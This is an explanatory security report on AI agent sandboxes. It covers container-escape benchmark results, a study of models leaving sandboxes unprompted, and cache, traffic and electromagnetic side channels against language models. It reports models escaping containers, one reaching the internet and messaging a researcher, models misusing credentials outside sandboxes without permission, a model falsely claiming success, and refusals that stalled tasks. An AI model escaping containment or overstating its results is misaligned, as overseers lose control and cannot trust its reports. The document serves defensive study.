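Vendors disagree about whether such cases are flaws in the sandbox. Amazon said the lookups in its sandbox were intended, while Google accepted the Antigravity reports as valid but gave them low priority. Tuttle argues that a sandbox has to achieve the same thing whether a failure is called an "escape" or a "bypass". The distinction makes no difference to someone whose password has leaked, but it matters for the repair because it affects which program someone has to change.

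Cursor's file flaws came from combining parts that each worked as designed. The sandbox allowed writing in the project folder, and the editor's extensions used the project's files as they had for years. Cursor's makers were in the best position to fix this, because they supplied both the sandbox and the editor and knew that an agent would be writing the files.

Fixing a bypass is harder when different companies make the sandbox and the trusted program. Docker's control socket works as documented, and many legitimate programs depend on it, so the makers of Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI had to keep their agents away from it. JFrog could repair each flaw in Artifactory, and OpenAI could stop using the program. OpenAI removed it after moving its research workloads into microVMs and temporarily denying them all outbound connections. Removal was the safer choice, since the agents had found at least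 four flaws in Artifactory within about two months.

No single company can easily fix the Vercel flaw because it depends on how servers outside Vercel's control handle certificates. Vercel can change what its sandbox lets through, but customers may have to decide whether each approved server is worth the risk.

The company that gives an agent permission to write a file or contact a service should generally be responsible for the consequences. Programs such as Git and Docker predate these agents, and their developers can't anticipate every sandbox that might be built around them. But an agent's maker can only account for the programs it knows about. On a home device, the owner may have added a backup script that runs whatever is in a certain folder, or a local service with no password, and only the owner can keep the agent away from those.

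## How often AI agents escape containers in tests

An owner who overlooks a script or an open service is safe only until something in the sandbox finds it. The most detailed evidence on how well AI models find a way out comes from SandboxEscapeBench, a container-escape test that Marchand and colleagues built at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### How the test works

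Each attempt takes place in a container inside a virtual machine, which stands in for the host. The researchers put a short text called a flag in a file on the virtual machine's disk, where the container should not be able to read it. An attempt succeeds only if the model submits the exact text of the flag. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, so it cannot damage the researchers' systems.

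The model can run any command in the container, usually as root. It has an internet connection but no search tool. Its instructions describe the job as authorised security research and tell it to escape, but do not reveal the container's weakness.

A security expert rated the difficulty of the 18 tasks from 1 to 5, mainly by how long an experienced professional would need.

| Level | Tasks | Estimated time | Example of a weakness |
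|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | Docker's control socket inside the container |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | Access to the host's process list |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | A published flaw in runc |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | A Kubernetes flaw that exposes the host's local services |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | A published flaw in an old kernel |

Two more experts later rated the tasks independently. One gave the same level as the first expert for 11 of the 18 tasks and the other for 10, and the ratings never differed by more than two levels.

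The researchers first tested nine models, with five attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

### First results

The table gives each model's share of successful attempts, with the range of true rates that would fit the data at 95% confidence.

| Model | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.39 to 0.59 |
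| GPT-5.2 | 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.11 to 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.24 |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each had 44 successes, and their success rates differ only because a few of GPT-5's attempts are missing. Both succeeded every time at levels 1 and 2 and scored 0.40 at level 3, with an interval of 0.26 to 0.56. In the original results, no model succeeded at level 4 or 5.

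Even weak models easily escaped through Docker's control socket. Eight of the nine models did so in all five attempts, and GPT-5 nano, which had the lowest overall score, did so in three.

GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but did much worse. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that it often stopped trying. About 46% of its attempts contained some form of refusal, often a request for proof of authorisation, while the Claude models hardly ever refused. In a sample of GPT-5.2's failures, it nearly always quit before using up its tokens. Its score of 0.27 therefore probably understates its ability.

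DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, wrongly claimed success in 87% of the failures that the researchers sampled, and submitted an average of 21 incorrect flags per attempt. An agent's own report of whether it escaped is poor evidence.

### Newer models

The researchers soon added results for newer models, limiting each attempt to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved all 18 tasks at least once and succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts.

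In all 14 of its failures, the model crashed the container or the virtual machine and could not run any more commands. The crash typically happened about a sixth of the way through the attempt. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and stop the agent. That outcome is less certain on a home device, where software may restart a crashed container automatically and the owner may blame a freeze on old hardware. The attacker could then try again.

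Eight of the tasks involve only a configuration mistake, and the other ten depend on a published software flaw. Splitting the completed attempts into these two groups shows where the newer models did better.

| Model | Token limit | Configuration mistakes | Published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 16 of 40 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 39 of 40 | 5 of 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 38 of 38 | 6 of 46 |
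| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 40 of 40 | 19 of 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 36 of 40 | 22 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 37 of 37 | 22 of 50 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 39 of 40 | 37 of 50 |

The best models of 2025 already escaped almost every badly configured container, so nearly all of the improvement is in escapes that exploit published flaws. Some of it may come from the token limit, which was 40 times higher for the newer models. The researchers did not rerun the older models with the higher limit, so the effect of the extra tokens is hard to separate from the effect of better models.

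The ten flaws date from 2016 to 2024. A device with current software should have none of them, but an old board may have several. During development, models twice used an easier flaw in the old kernel instead of the one the researchers had intended.

The expert's difficulty ratings poorly predicted how often models succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 failed every attempt at level 4 but scored between 0.33 and 0.47 at level 5. Both level 4 tasks involve Kubernetes, which household devices rarely run. Without the four orchestration tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rises from 84% to 90%.

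The revised paper gives three success rates for Claude Opus 4.5. The original 0.49 is 44 successes out of 90 planned attempts. The new results table leaves out six interrupted attempts and gives 0.52. The update's text gives 56%, which is probably the share of tasks that the model solved at least once (10 of 18), because the next sentence uses that measure for Mythos Preview. The paper still includes the earlier statement that no model succeeded at level 5, but the new table shows Opus 4.5 solving a level 5 task in two of five attempts.

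Other tests of Mythos Preview are consistent with these results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) describes an internal test in which Anthropic told the model to try to escape a restricted sandbox. The model wrote an exploit, reached the internet and sent a message to the researcher in charge.

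No one seems to have published SandboxEscapeBench scores for the models that followed. Those models are probably at least as good at escaping, since Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored modestly above Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as writing exploits. Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests.

### Token budgets, hints and repeated attempts

Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This is an average over many tasks, and a model may fail a particular task every time until the budget reaches a certain size. If a model fails to escape within 100,000 tokens, that is therefore weak evidence that it can't. On the harder tasks, the newest models' scores stopped rising well before 100 million tokens, largely because of crashes.

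In a separate experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 which weakness the container had. Both then escaped much sooner with fewer than 100,000 tokens, so finding the weakness had taken up much of their early effort. With more tokens, the hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. An attacker who knows a device's kernel or runtime version can look up that version's published flaws and give a model the same kind of help.

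An attacker can also try more than once. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.4 of escape, the chance of at least one escape in k = 5 attempts is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. If an attempt costs roughly $1, all five would cost an attacker about $5.

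The actual results were much lower. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both averaged about 0.4 at level 3, but each solved only three of the seven tasks (43%) when given five attempts per task. Repeated attempts added little for Opus 4.5 because it succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts at three of the tasks and in none at the other four.

The formula works better for a single task with its own value of p. Mythos Preview succeeded in two of five attempts at one Kubernetes task, so retries would probably help there. Five failures do not prove that a task is impossible. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all five attempts 59% of the time, but would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

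Attempts on a real device would affect one another. A crash might lead the owner to investigate or update the device, which would make the next attempt harder. Notes that an agent left during an earlier attempt could make later ones easier, as happened when OpenAI's agents shared routes and passwords through Artifactory.

An attacker's money may be better spent on one long attempt or several short ones, depending on the weakness. In one task that involved excessive file-reading rights, successful attempts all used a similar number of tokens, so a model that stopped too early had little chance. Successful attempts through the host's process list varied widely in length, so retrying may be a better use of the same budget.

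### What the scores leave out

In SandboxEscapeBench, the researchers put a known weakness in every container and told the model to escape, so the scores do not estimate how often agents escape in everyday use. Nobody monitored the container, and the model did not need to hide what it was doing. The tests also excluded hardware side channels, escapes from virtual machines and attempts to persuade people to help.

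Other choices may have made the scores too low. The agent software was simple, with no web search or memory between sessions, and a better-equipped agent might score higher. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* says that AISI limited the public tasks to known kinds of weakness and kept a private set for its own tests.

Newer models can also look for flaws that nobody has published. News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to exceed the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, either write working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack. A fully patched device may therefore not be safe from the strongest models, though SandboxEscapeBench does not measure that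 risk.

There is also little evidence on hardened containers. Marchand and colleagues cite a study by Lin et al. (2018), in which namespaces and control groups alone blocked 22% of the attacks that tried to gain extra privileges. Capabilities, system-call filters and mandatory access control blocked 68%. Those measures should make escape harder for an AI model, but the study is too old to show how well they would work against current models and recent kernel flaws.

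The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) groups SandboxEscapeBench with five other papers, but at least two of those don't measure escapes. RedCode uses more than 4,000 cases to test whether agents will run or write risky code. SandboxEval checks whether the software researchers use to test models allows data leaks or unwanted network access.

### Small models on small devices

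None of the models in SandboxEscapeBench could realistically run on a cheap single-board computer. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 have downloadable weights but need far more memory than such boards have. GPT-5 nano is small, but OpenAI runs it on its own servers.

Small models are probably much worse at working out an escape on their own. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-120B never succeeded at level 3 or above. But GPT-OSS-120B escaped every time it had access to Docker's control socket or the host's process list, so configuration mistakes still need fixing even when the model is weak.

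A small model on the device also gives little protection against a human attacker, who can write the exploit beforehand or have a stronger model write it. The agent then only has to run it. Many agents on small boards use a cloud model, and the board's memory does not limit that model's abilities.

### Whether models leave when nobody tells them to

In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested whether Anthropic's models leave a weak sandbox during ordinary work. They gave the models routine system-maintenance tasks and placed something useful, such as a password or an important file, outside the sandbox. The models could not finish some tasks without it. The prompts encouraged thoroughness or urgency but never permitted the models to leave the sandbox.

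The researchers used 26 sandboxes, ranging from light restrictions to full virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, they made the weaknesses easy to find so that the results would depend on the model's choices rather than its hacking skill.

| Model | Scenarios with clear misuse of what was outside |
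|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 0.6% to 1.6% |

Misuse here means a use that no reasonable reading of the scenario allowed. The four newest models still looked outside the container, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. On a badly configured home device, even looking could put a private login key into the conversation and send it to the model's provider.

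Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that these rates are not estimates of behaviour in real use. The scenarios were deliberately tempting and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, both of which probably raised the rates. However, the four newest models said they suspected they were being tested in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The newer models may therefore show less restraint when they believe the work is real.

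Anthropic also reviewed its records of more than 141,000 tests and found three unplanned cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems without permission, according to News Anyway. These figures don't give an escape rate, because many of the tests may have offered no way to escape. Clubic attributes the cases to a configuration error at Irregular, a company that ran tests for Anthropic.

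Describing the sandbox in the model's instructions and adding six rules reduced attempts to go outside it by 68% to 96%. One rule banned reading the host's files outside the workspace, and another required the model to stop and tell someone if the task needed more access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the rate for recent models fell to about 2% or less. Mythos 5 still went outside the sandbox in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

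Written rules are therefore an easy precaution against an agent that oversteps while trying to complete its task. They are much less dependable once an attacker has injected instructions, and they have no effect on hostile code already running in the container.

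## Cache and network-traffic side channels

Hostile code can gather information about other programs on the device without leaving its container, because they share one processor. If the agent's model runs on the device, its output can leak through the processor's cache. If the model runs on a provider's servers, someone watching the network can learn about the conversation from the size and timing of encrypted messages.

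### What a cache reveals

Fetching data from main memory is slow, so a processor keeps copies of recently used data in its cache. It moves data in blocks called cache lines, usually 64 bytes long. In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) measured read times on an Intel machine of about 100 processor cycles from the cache and about 370 from main memory. Any program can detect this difference by timing its own reads.

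A program can't normally read another program's memory, but two programs that open the same file usually share the kernel's single copy of it. A spy program can remove a line of that file from the cache, wait a moment and read it again. A fast read means another program has used the same line in the meantime.

For most files this reveals little, but a language model looks up each token's row in a large table before it can process the token. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) lists 128,256 possible tokens for Llama 3.2 1B, with 2,048 values for each. At two bytes per value, a row takes up 4,096 bytes, or 64 cache lines of 64 bytes each. The row for token number n starts n × 4,096 bytes into the table, so a spy that detects a read 4,096,000 bytes into the table knows that the model has just looked up token 1,000. Compressed models have shorter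 rows, such as 16 lines at four bits per value, but each token still has its own row.

The model also feeds each token it generates back in as input, so the lookups reveal its replies as well as the user's prompt.

### Recovering text from a local model

In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) exploited this leak with a program that had no special privileges, like one a user might install from an app store. The program needed read access to the model's file but never sent the model a request. The researchers tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, on a desktop computer with an Intel 13900K processor.

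A model generates its reply one token at a time and at a steady pace, so the attacker sees the tokens in order. Some readings are missing or false, and the researchers trained another language model to correct them, partly by checking which readings fit that pace. The recovered replies had an average error of 5.2%, measured by the number of character changes needed to match the originals.

Prompts were harder to recover because the model looks up all their tokens at nearly the same time, which scrambles their order. The average error was 17.3%, but it rose to about two thirds for prompts of around 200 tokens. An agent's prompts are usually much longer than that, so its replies are probably at greater risk than its prompts.

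Gao and colleagues still count 99.9% of the prompts as leaked, because the recovered text was close enough in meaning. This measure is generous, since 95.8% still counted as leaked in a separate comparison where they guessed the prompts from the recovered replies, without the prompts' cache data. This cache data mattered more for recovering the exact wording, which an attacker needs to steal a password.

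The attack worked on all ten tested programs for running local models, including Ollama and llama.cpp, when the CPU did the work, and on nine of the ten when a GPU did most of it. The exception, Hugging Face's Transformers, looked up the tokens on the GPU, where the attacker couldn't see them.

Adiletta and Sunar ran a spy program on the same Intel server processor as the model, in a machine with an Nvidia graphics card. They watched only part of the vocabulary, because the rows left the cache before the spy program could check a long list. A list of about 200 tokens worked best. With common English words on the list, they recovered up to 40% of the tokens in a reply from Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the listed tokens were words such as "the" and "and", so the recovered tokens carried much less than 40% of the meaning.

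In the other test, which is more worrying for agents, the model wrote code containing an API key. Models split random strings like this key into tokens from a fairly small set, so watching a short list of tokens covered more of it. A single reply leaked 80% to 90% of the key on average, and full recovery took between 9 and 66 replies, depending on how many tokens the spy watched. An agent that writes the same key into many commands would provide that repetition. Keeping keys out of the model's context, as Vercel's and Docker's proxies do, removes this risk.

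Both attacks require the spy and the model to share the table, in memory that the main processor can reach. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model small enough to fit on a graphics card usually keeps its table there. They attacked a later step, in which the main processor converts each token's number back into text. Their spy can't share the memory used for this conversion, so it fills the processor core's smallest cache with its own data and checks which parts the conversion has pushed out.

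That cache has only 64 sections for tens of thousands of tokens, so it is almost impossible to identify a token from a single reading. The researchers trained a language model to reconstruct a plausible text from the whole sequence of readings. In controlled tests on general questions, an AI judge accepted between 57% and 87% of the reconstructed replies as having the same meaning as the originals. On a live OpenClaw agent running the small model Phi-3-mini, the judge accepted 30% of the reconstructed opening segments, compared with 62% in the matching controlled test.

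Even the 30% figure may be too high, because the judge accepted one reconstruction that replaced fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome with cyanobacteria and fungi. But other reconstructions were exact copies, so some private replies would leak in full.

| | Gao and colleagues | Adiletta and Sunar | Weiss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spy's position | Any core of the same processor | Same or neighbouring core | Same core, at the same time |
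| Shared memory | The model's file | The model's file | Only the code that converts tokens to text |
| Other conditions | Main processor looks up the tokens | Main processor can reach the table | Spy can query the model, which keeps running |
| Main result | Replies recovered with 5.2% error | Up to 40% of English tokens | 30% of opening segments on OpenClaw |

All three teams used Intel processors. Each core in a Raspberry Pi can run only one program at once, so the attack by Weiss and colleagues wouldn't work there in its present form. The other two attacks might work, because a Raspberry Pi also has caches and can run llama.cpp, but no one seems to have tested them there.

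### Containers, virtual machines and other defenses

In all three studies, the spy and the model ran as ordinary programs on the same operating system. The effect of adding a container or virtual machine therefore has to be inferred from the conditions each attack needs.

A container doesn't separate the processor's caches. It blocks the two attacks on the model's table only if the spy can't open the model's file and the kernel doesn't merge identical memory. If the owner mounts one folder of models in several containers, those containers can share the model's file in memory, even if the folder is read-only. The attack by Weiss and colleagues needs only a shared copy of the conversion code, and containers built from the same image can have one.

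A virtual machine keeps its own copies of files in memory, which should stop all three attacks as published. However, some hosts save memory by keeping a single copy of data that is identical across virtual machines. Adiletta and Sunar warn that this lets a spy in one virtual machine monitor a model in another. Turning the feature off prevents this but uses more memory.

Other defenses work without a virtual machine:

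| Defense | What it protects against | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Load a private copy of the model | Spying through the shared file | Loading takes 17% longer, and two or more copies use about 32% more memory |
| Stop cores from running two programs at once | The attack by Weiss and colleagues | 25% to 35% lower performance |
| Restart the model regularly | The same attack, until the spy has sampled the new copy | A delay while the model loads |
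| Reserve part of the cache for the model | Spying through the cache that all cores share | Usually available only on server processors |
| Read the table in the same pattern for every token | Any spying on the table | Many extra reads |

Running the spy and the model on separate cores doesn't stop the attack by Gao and colleagues, because the cores share their largest cache. In the attack by Weiss and colleagues, restarting the model forces the spy to start again, because what it has learned applies only to one running copy. Collecting new sample readings takes about six minutes with 250 unusual requests, or about three hours with ordinary ones. The researchers then needed up to six hours to train the decoding model for a reply's opening segment, and up to four days to train the one for the rest. But a spy that has sampled a running copy could record readings of private replies and decode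 them later, so only frequent restarts would help much.

A constant reading pattern is the most thorough of these defenses, but its simplest form would require reading the whole table for every token. For Llama 3.2 1B, that is about 525 megabytes instead of 4 kilobytes. Adiletta and Sunar suggest adding random reads as an alternative with less overhead, though they haven't shown that either method is practical.

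For most owners, the simplest precaution is to keep unfamiliar programs off the machine that runs the model. None of these measures hides the electromagnetic signal from a model's output layer, which Alhalawani and colleagues recorded with a probe beside the chip.

### Spectre on small boards and across virtual machines

The attacks on models reveal which memory a program has used, whereas Spectre-type flaws can reveal the contents of memory that the attacker isn't allowed to read. Suppose a program has a list of 16 values and checks that any requested position is below 16. The processor may have to wait for the limit to arrive from main memory, so it guesses the result of the check and carries on. After many valid requests, an attacker asks for position 5,000. The processor guesses that this is valid too and reads whatever is there, such as a password byte with the value 83. If the program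 then uses that byte to choose a row in a second table, row 83 enters the cache. The processor detects the mistake and discards its results, but the row stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read of each of the 256 possible rows. Row 83 loads faster than the others, which reveals that the byte is 83.

A processor is vulnerable only if it runs far enough ahead on a wrong guess to make that second read. Simple cores that execute instructions in order normally don't. Arm, which designs the cores in most small boards, publishes a list of the ones that Spectre affects.

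| Board | Cores | On Arm's list |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 3 and Zero 2 W | Cortex-A53 | No |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | Cortex-A72 | Yes |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | Cortex-A76 | Yes |
| Orange Pi 5 | Cortex-A76 and Cortex-A55 | Only the Cortex-A76 cores |

An older, slower board can therefore be safer from Spectre-type flaws, but it may still be vulnerable to ordinary cache timing attacks, which don't depend on the processor guessing wrong. Newer boards rely partly on kernel and firmware updates for protection, so a long patch gap leaves them open to Spectre-type flaws as well.

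Virtual machines don't fully block these attacks. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich described VMScape, in which code in a virtual machine reads memory from the program that manages it on the host. The attack affects several generations of AMD processors and some older Intel ones. On one AMD processor, it leaked 32 bytes per second. At that rate, reading a gigabyte would take about a year, so an attacker needs to know roughly where a secret is. Once they find it, they could read a short password in a second or two. Linux now clears the processor's stored branch predictions before the host program runs again, which slows ordinary use by about 1%.

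The same month, researchers at VU Amsterdam combined an Intel flaw known since 2018 with a Spectre-type flaw to steal a web server's private key from a neighbouring virtual machine. An old laptop or a cheap rented server is more likely than a new machine to have a processor with such flaws.

### Topics from encrypted traffic

When an agent uses a cloud model, no program on the device can monitor the model's table, but every reply crosses the network. Encryption hides the words but not their length, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. Many services also stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model generates it. An observer can see a sequence of message sizes that depends on the words.

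In 2024, Roy Weiss and others used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to infer only the topic, using message sizes and the time between messages. Their method works on some services that group tokens together, even though grouping makes individual token lengths harder to determine.

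The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models from major providers. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart, keeping 20 of the 100 versions for testing. On a scale where 100% means perfect separation, the paper's results table shows 13 models at 98% or higher and 17 above 97%, although the text says 17 were above 98%.

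An observer of a real network would have a harder job, because very few conversations are about any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results to a network with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. If the classifier catches a share r of the conversations on the topic and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of its alarms that are correct is

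r / (r + 10,000 × f)

For 17 of the models, every alarm was projected to be correct if the observer aimed to catch only 20% of the conversations on the topic. But for four of those models, only 10.5% of the alarms would be correct if the observer aimed to catch half.

The test set probably contained 2,343 unrelated conversations, since that is a fifth of 11,716 and a single false alarm among that many would produce that 10.5%. The perfect results would then mean no false alarms in about 2,300 conversations. Even one would have reduced the share of correct alarms at the 20% level to 4.5%. The test was too small to establish that surveillance on this scale would work, and McDonald and Bar Or advise a cautious reading. An observer who already suspects one person faces a much easier problem, since far fewer unrelated conversations are involved.

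### Padding and its limits

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had added protections by August, followed by Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to make changes or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each streamed message, and Mistral does something similar.

The researchers measured padding and two alternatives on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

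| Countermeasure | Classifier's score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

Even these small drops can matter, because a slightly less accurate classifier can produce far too many false alarms to be useful on a busy network. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, describes the remaining risk on Azure as no longer practical.

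*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying language models and found full protection in only one. The attack recovered about 70% of the information in conversations with medical and legal applications, including the users' prompts. The attacker first had to use the same application and record thousands of sample conversations, so the attack is better suited to a narrow medical service than to a general assistant, whose conversations could be about anything.

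The two papers also seem to disagree about whether OpenAI pads its API traffic. *NetEcho* reports that padding covered the website but not the API, whereas McDonald and Bar Or cite a change to OpenAI's programming library as evidence that the API has padding. Agents use the API, so an owner can't assume that a protection announced for a chatbot also covers an agent.

Padding hides packet sizes but leaves timing visible. Speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several tokens and then checking them, is one source of timing leaks. It is unrelated to the speculative execution that Spectre exploits in processors. A study quoted in Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* used the resulting traffic patterns to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Accuracy was between 78% and 100% when the model's replies varied little, but as low as 24% for one method when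 they varied more. The study's proposed defenses include packet padding and grouping tokens.

### What an agent's traffic reveals

An agent's traffic has more structure than a chatbot's. It may contain a short request, a pause while a tool runs, a large download and then another model call. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, trained a classifier on recorded traffic between users and online agents. It identified what an agent was doing, such as searching the web or running code, with 94.1% accuracy across five activities, and which of 50 agents a person was using with 86.7% accuracy.

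The researchers then used people's choice of agents to guess their occupations. For 49 real participants, the correct occupational group, out of 12, was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The method relies on people using specialised agents, such as one for medical diagnosis, so someone with a single general assistant at home would reveal less.

Groups of agents also leak information through their network traffic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that an observer could identify which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was working on with up to 90.7% accuracy. The observer could still identify the task from the traffic of just one agent in the team. Real surveillance would be harder, because the observer in these tests knew the ten possible kinds of task in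 advance and could tell where each task began and ended.

Microsoft lists internet providers and people on the same local network or Wi-Fi router among the possible observers. Someone who hijacks a home router or operates a café's Wi-Fi could also record the traffic. An agent that runs all day gives observers many model calls to compare, and McDonald and Bar Or expect repeated conversations from one person to make the topic easier to identify.

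An agent working unattended, such as one that sorts files overnight, has less need for streaming than a chatbot, whose users like to see answers appear word by word. If the software allows it, the agent's owner can turn off streaming and receive each reply in one piece. This removes the sequence of token sizes but adds a short wait, and the total length and the pauses between calls remain visible. Microsoft also recommends using a VPN on untrusted networks. A VPN hides the destination from the local network and makes the traffic harder to separate, but the VPN provider can then observe the traffic instead.

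## Electromagnetic and power side channels on edge devices

Running the model on the device itself and keeping unfamiliar programs off it prevents both network observation and cache attacks. Someone beside the device may still be able to learn what the model is writing, because a processor's power use and magnetic field change with the data it processes.

### Why a processor gives off a signal

A processor stores bits as electric charge. Changing a bit moves some of that charge, so the chip draws more current when many bits change at once. The changing current creates a changing magnetic field around the chip and its power supply. A small coil, or probe, near the board turns this field into a voltage that an oscilloscope can record.

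When a processor overwrites a value, the signal is slightly stronger if more bits change. Replacing 0110 with 1010 changes two bits, while replacing it with 1001 changes all four. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of changed bits, or just the number of ones in a value, predicted the signal from small Nvidia boards well enough to reveal numbers inside a neural network.

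One such difference is tiny, and many other circuits switch at the same moment. An attacker can overcome this noise if the secret never changes, as is the case for a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In a method called correlation analysis, the attacker records the same calculation many times with different known inputs and checks which value of a weight fits the recordings best. Suppose a weight is either 3 or 5, and the processor multiplies it by 1, 3 and 5. A weight of 3 gives 3, 9 and 15, which contain two, two and four ones in binary. A weight of 5 gives 5, 15 and 25, which contain two, four and three. If the signal is strongest for the last input, the weight is probably 3.

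A private message may pass through the processor only once, which gives too little data for correlation analysis. The attacker can instead use a profiling attack, taking most of the measurements beforehand on the same kind of board. They run the same model on their board and record the signal while it produces known words, then train a machine-learning program to match signals to words. Later, they record the victim's device and use the program to predict the words. Cheap mass-produced boards suit this attack because an identical one is easy to buy.

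The early attacks on neural networks targeted microcontrollers, the simple chips in household appliances. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues published one, CSI NN, in 2019 and describe it in *SCA Strikes Back*. They recovered a network's layers, neurons, activation functions and weights by feeding it known random inputs, without any of its training data. *Leaky Nets* (2021) used power consumption and timing to recover models and their inputs from similar chips. The chips in CSI NN ran at 20 and 84 MHz. A modern board is harder to measure because it runs more than ten times as fast, on several cores, and its operating system and other programs add noise.

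### Reading words from a Raspberry Pi

In 2026, Alhalawani and colleagues attacked a language model, LLaMA 3.2 1B, on a Raspberry Pi 5. They measured the last step in producing each token. By then, the model has condensed the text so far into a list of 2,048 numbers called the last hidden state, h. It multiplies h by a large table, W, which has one row for each of its 128,256 possible tokens, like the table that the cache attacks monitored. The result, z, is a list with a score for every token:

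z = Wh

To get one token's score, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in h and adds up the results. It then chooses the next token according to the scores. An example with only two numbers in h and three possible tokens shows why an attacker wants h:

| Token | Row of W | Score with the true h, (2, 1) | Score with an estimate, (1.8, 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancer | (3, 0) | 6 | 5.4 |
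| sadness | (1, 2) | 4 | 4.4 |
| hello | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.3 |

The estimate is slightly wrong, but "cancer" still has the highest score. A worse estimate, such as (1, 2), would give scores of 3, 5 and 2, so "sadness" would have the highest score instead. Anyone can download W with the model, so an attacker who can estimate h from the signal can calculate the scores on another computer. The attacker also has plenty to measure, because the real multiplication takes about 263 million small multiplications, all involving h, and lasted 22.5 milliseconds in the tests.

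The researchers chose 50 words about health and privacy, such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression". They recorded the model writing each one 2,415 times, which gave 120,750 recordings. They used most of these for training and kept 18,113 for the final test.

When choosing among the 50 known words, the attack program was right 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. The researchers converted each recording into a picture of the signal's strength at each frequency over time, then used a network originally trained to recognise photographs. Networks that worked on the raw recordings were right only 5% to 7% of the time.

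Another version of the attack estimated h and ranked all 128,256 tokens by their scores. For the 50 known words, the correct token came first in 94.3% of tests. This version needed more training data:

| Recordings per word | Correct among 50 known words | Correct among all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.1% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 93.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 | 96.4% | 89.9% |

An attacker can collect all of these recordings at home, so the amount of data is not much of an obstacle.

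### Words the attack has not learned

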